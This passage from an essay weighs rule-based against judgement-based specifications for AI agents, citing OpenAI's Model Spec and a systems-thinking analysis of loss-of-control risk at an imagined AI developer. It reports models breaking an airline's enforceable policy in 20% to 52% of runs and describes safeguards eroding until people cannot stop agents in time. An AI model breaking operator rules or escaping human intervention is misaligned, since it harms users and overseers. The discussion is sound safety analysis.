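The Model Spec still contains rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. This settles some conflicts in advance, much as a ranking of traffic rules does. A new section covers how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

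The calendar example shows why this is attractive. Suppose the user's partner is driving them to the clinic but isn't listed as an attendee. If the appointment moves, Doshi and colleagues' first specification prevents the agent from telling the partner the new time unless the user intervenes. A model with good judgement would tell the partner but not Bob. Engineers could add exceptions for partners, carers, parents and assistants, but the list would never be complete.

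But a lapse of judgement caused the leak. GPT-5 had the airline's policy in its instructions and still broke an enforceable rule in at least 20% of runs. The figure for GPT-4o was 52%, so better models help a lot. Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-5. Hong and colleagues reply that a company handling medical records has to know that certain actions cannot happen, which a falling error rate doesn't establish.

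The two camps also disagree about how literally an agent should follow instructions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and not simply carry out their literal words. Hong and colleagues criticise a test that treats excessively literal obedience as unsafe. They argue that when an agent updates a medical record, following the explicit instruction may be better than guessing the intention. Both positions seem right for the cases their supporters have in mind, since a wrong guess about a dose could kill someone but one about a restaurant booking is only a nuisance.

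Principles also need validation, usually with a set of examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples don't show what the document requires in difficult cases. The same problem arises when engineers test a formula, because examples that come out the same under every reading can't show which reading is in use. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods.

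An agent can have both kinds of specification, with code to block the calls it must never make and trained judgement to choose among the rest. A hazard analysis can help decide which calls to block and which to leave to judgement. Tetteh and colleagues, for example, used a single STPA as the basis for both their instructions to the language model and their rules for the software around it. A general agent will have to rely much more on judgement.

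### The organisation around the agent

Hazard analysis can also cover the organisation that uses the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an imaginary company that develops advanced AI and uses its own agents to write code. The loss of most concern is that people can no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Tests of the model alone can miss this risk, because it also depends on reviewers, monitoring, company policies and the people with authority to intervene.

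They used three methods and reconstructed the company from public documents:

- One method, designed for early concepts, compares what an organisation says it will do with who is supposed to do it. It found duties with no named owner, and decisions with no described feedback to show whether they were working.
- STPA showed that a correct intervention can come too late to help. This is the brake command after the response time, with a committee in place of a computer.
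- The third method looks at how everyday work varies. It showed how safeguards can weaken through a series of small, reasonable adjustments, without any single failure.

The first group of findings may reflect gaps only in the published documents, since a real company could have people responsible for these duties without naming them. Carlucci and colleagues also accept that other analysts would draw the system differently and find different hazards. They didn't estimate how likely the hazards are, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count. The analysis does produce specific questions for a developer, such as who has the authority to restrict an agent and how quickly they would learn that they need to.
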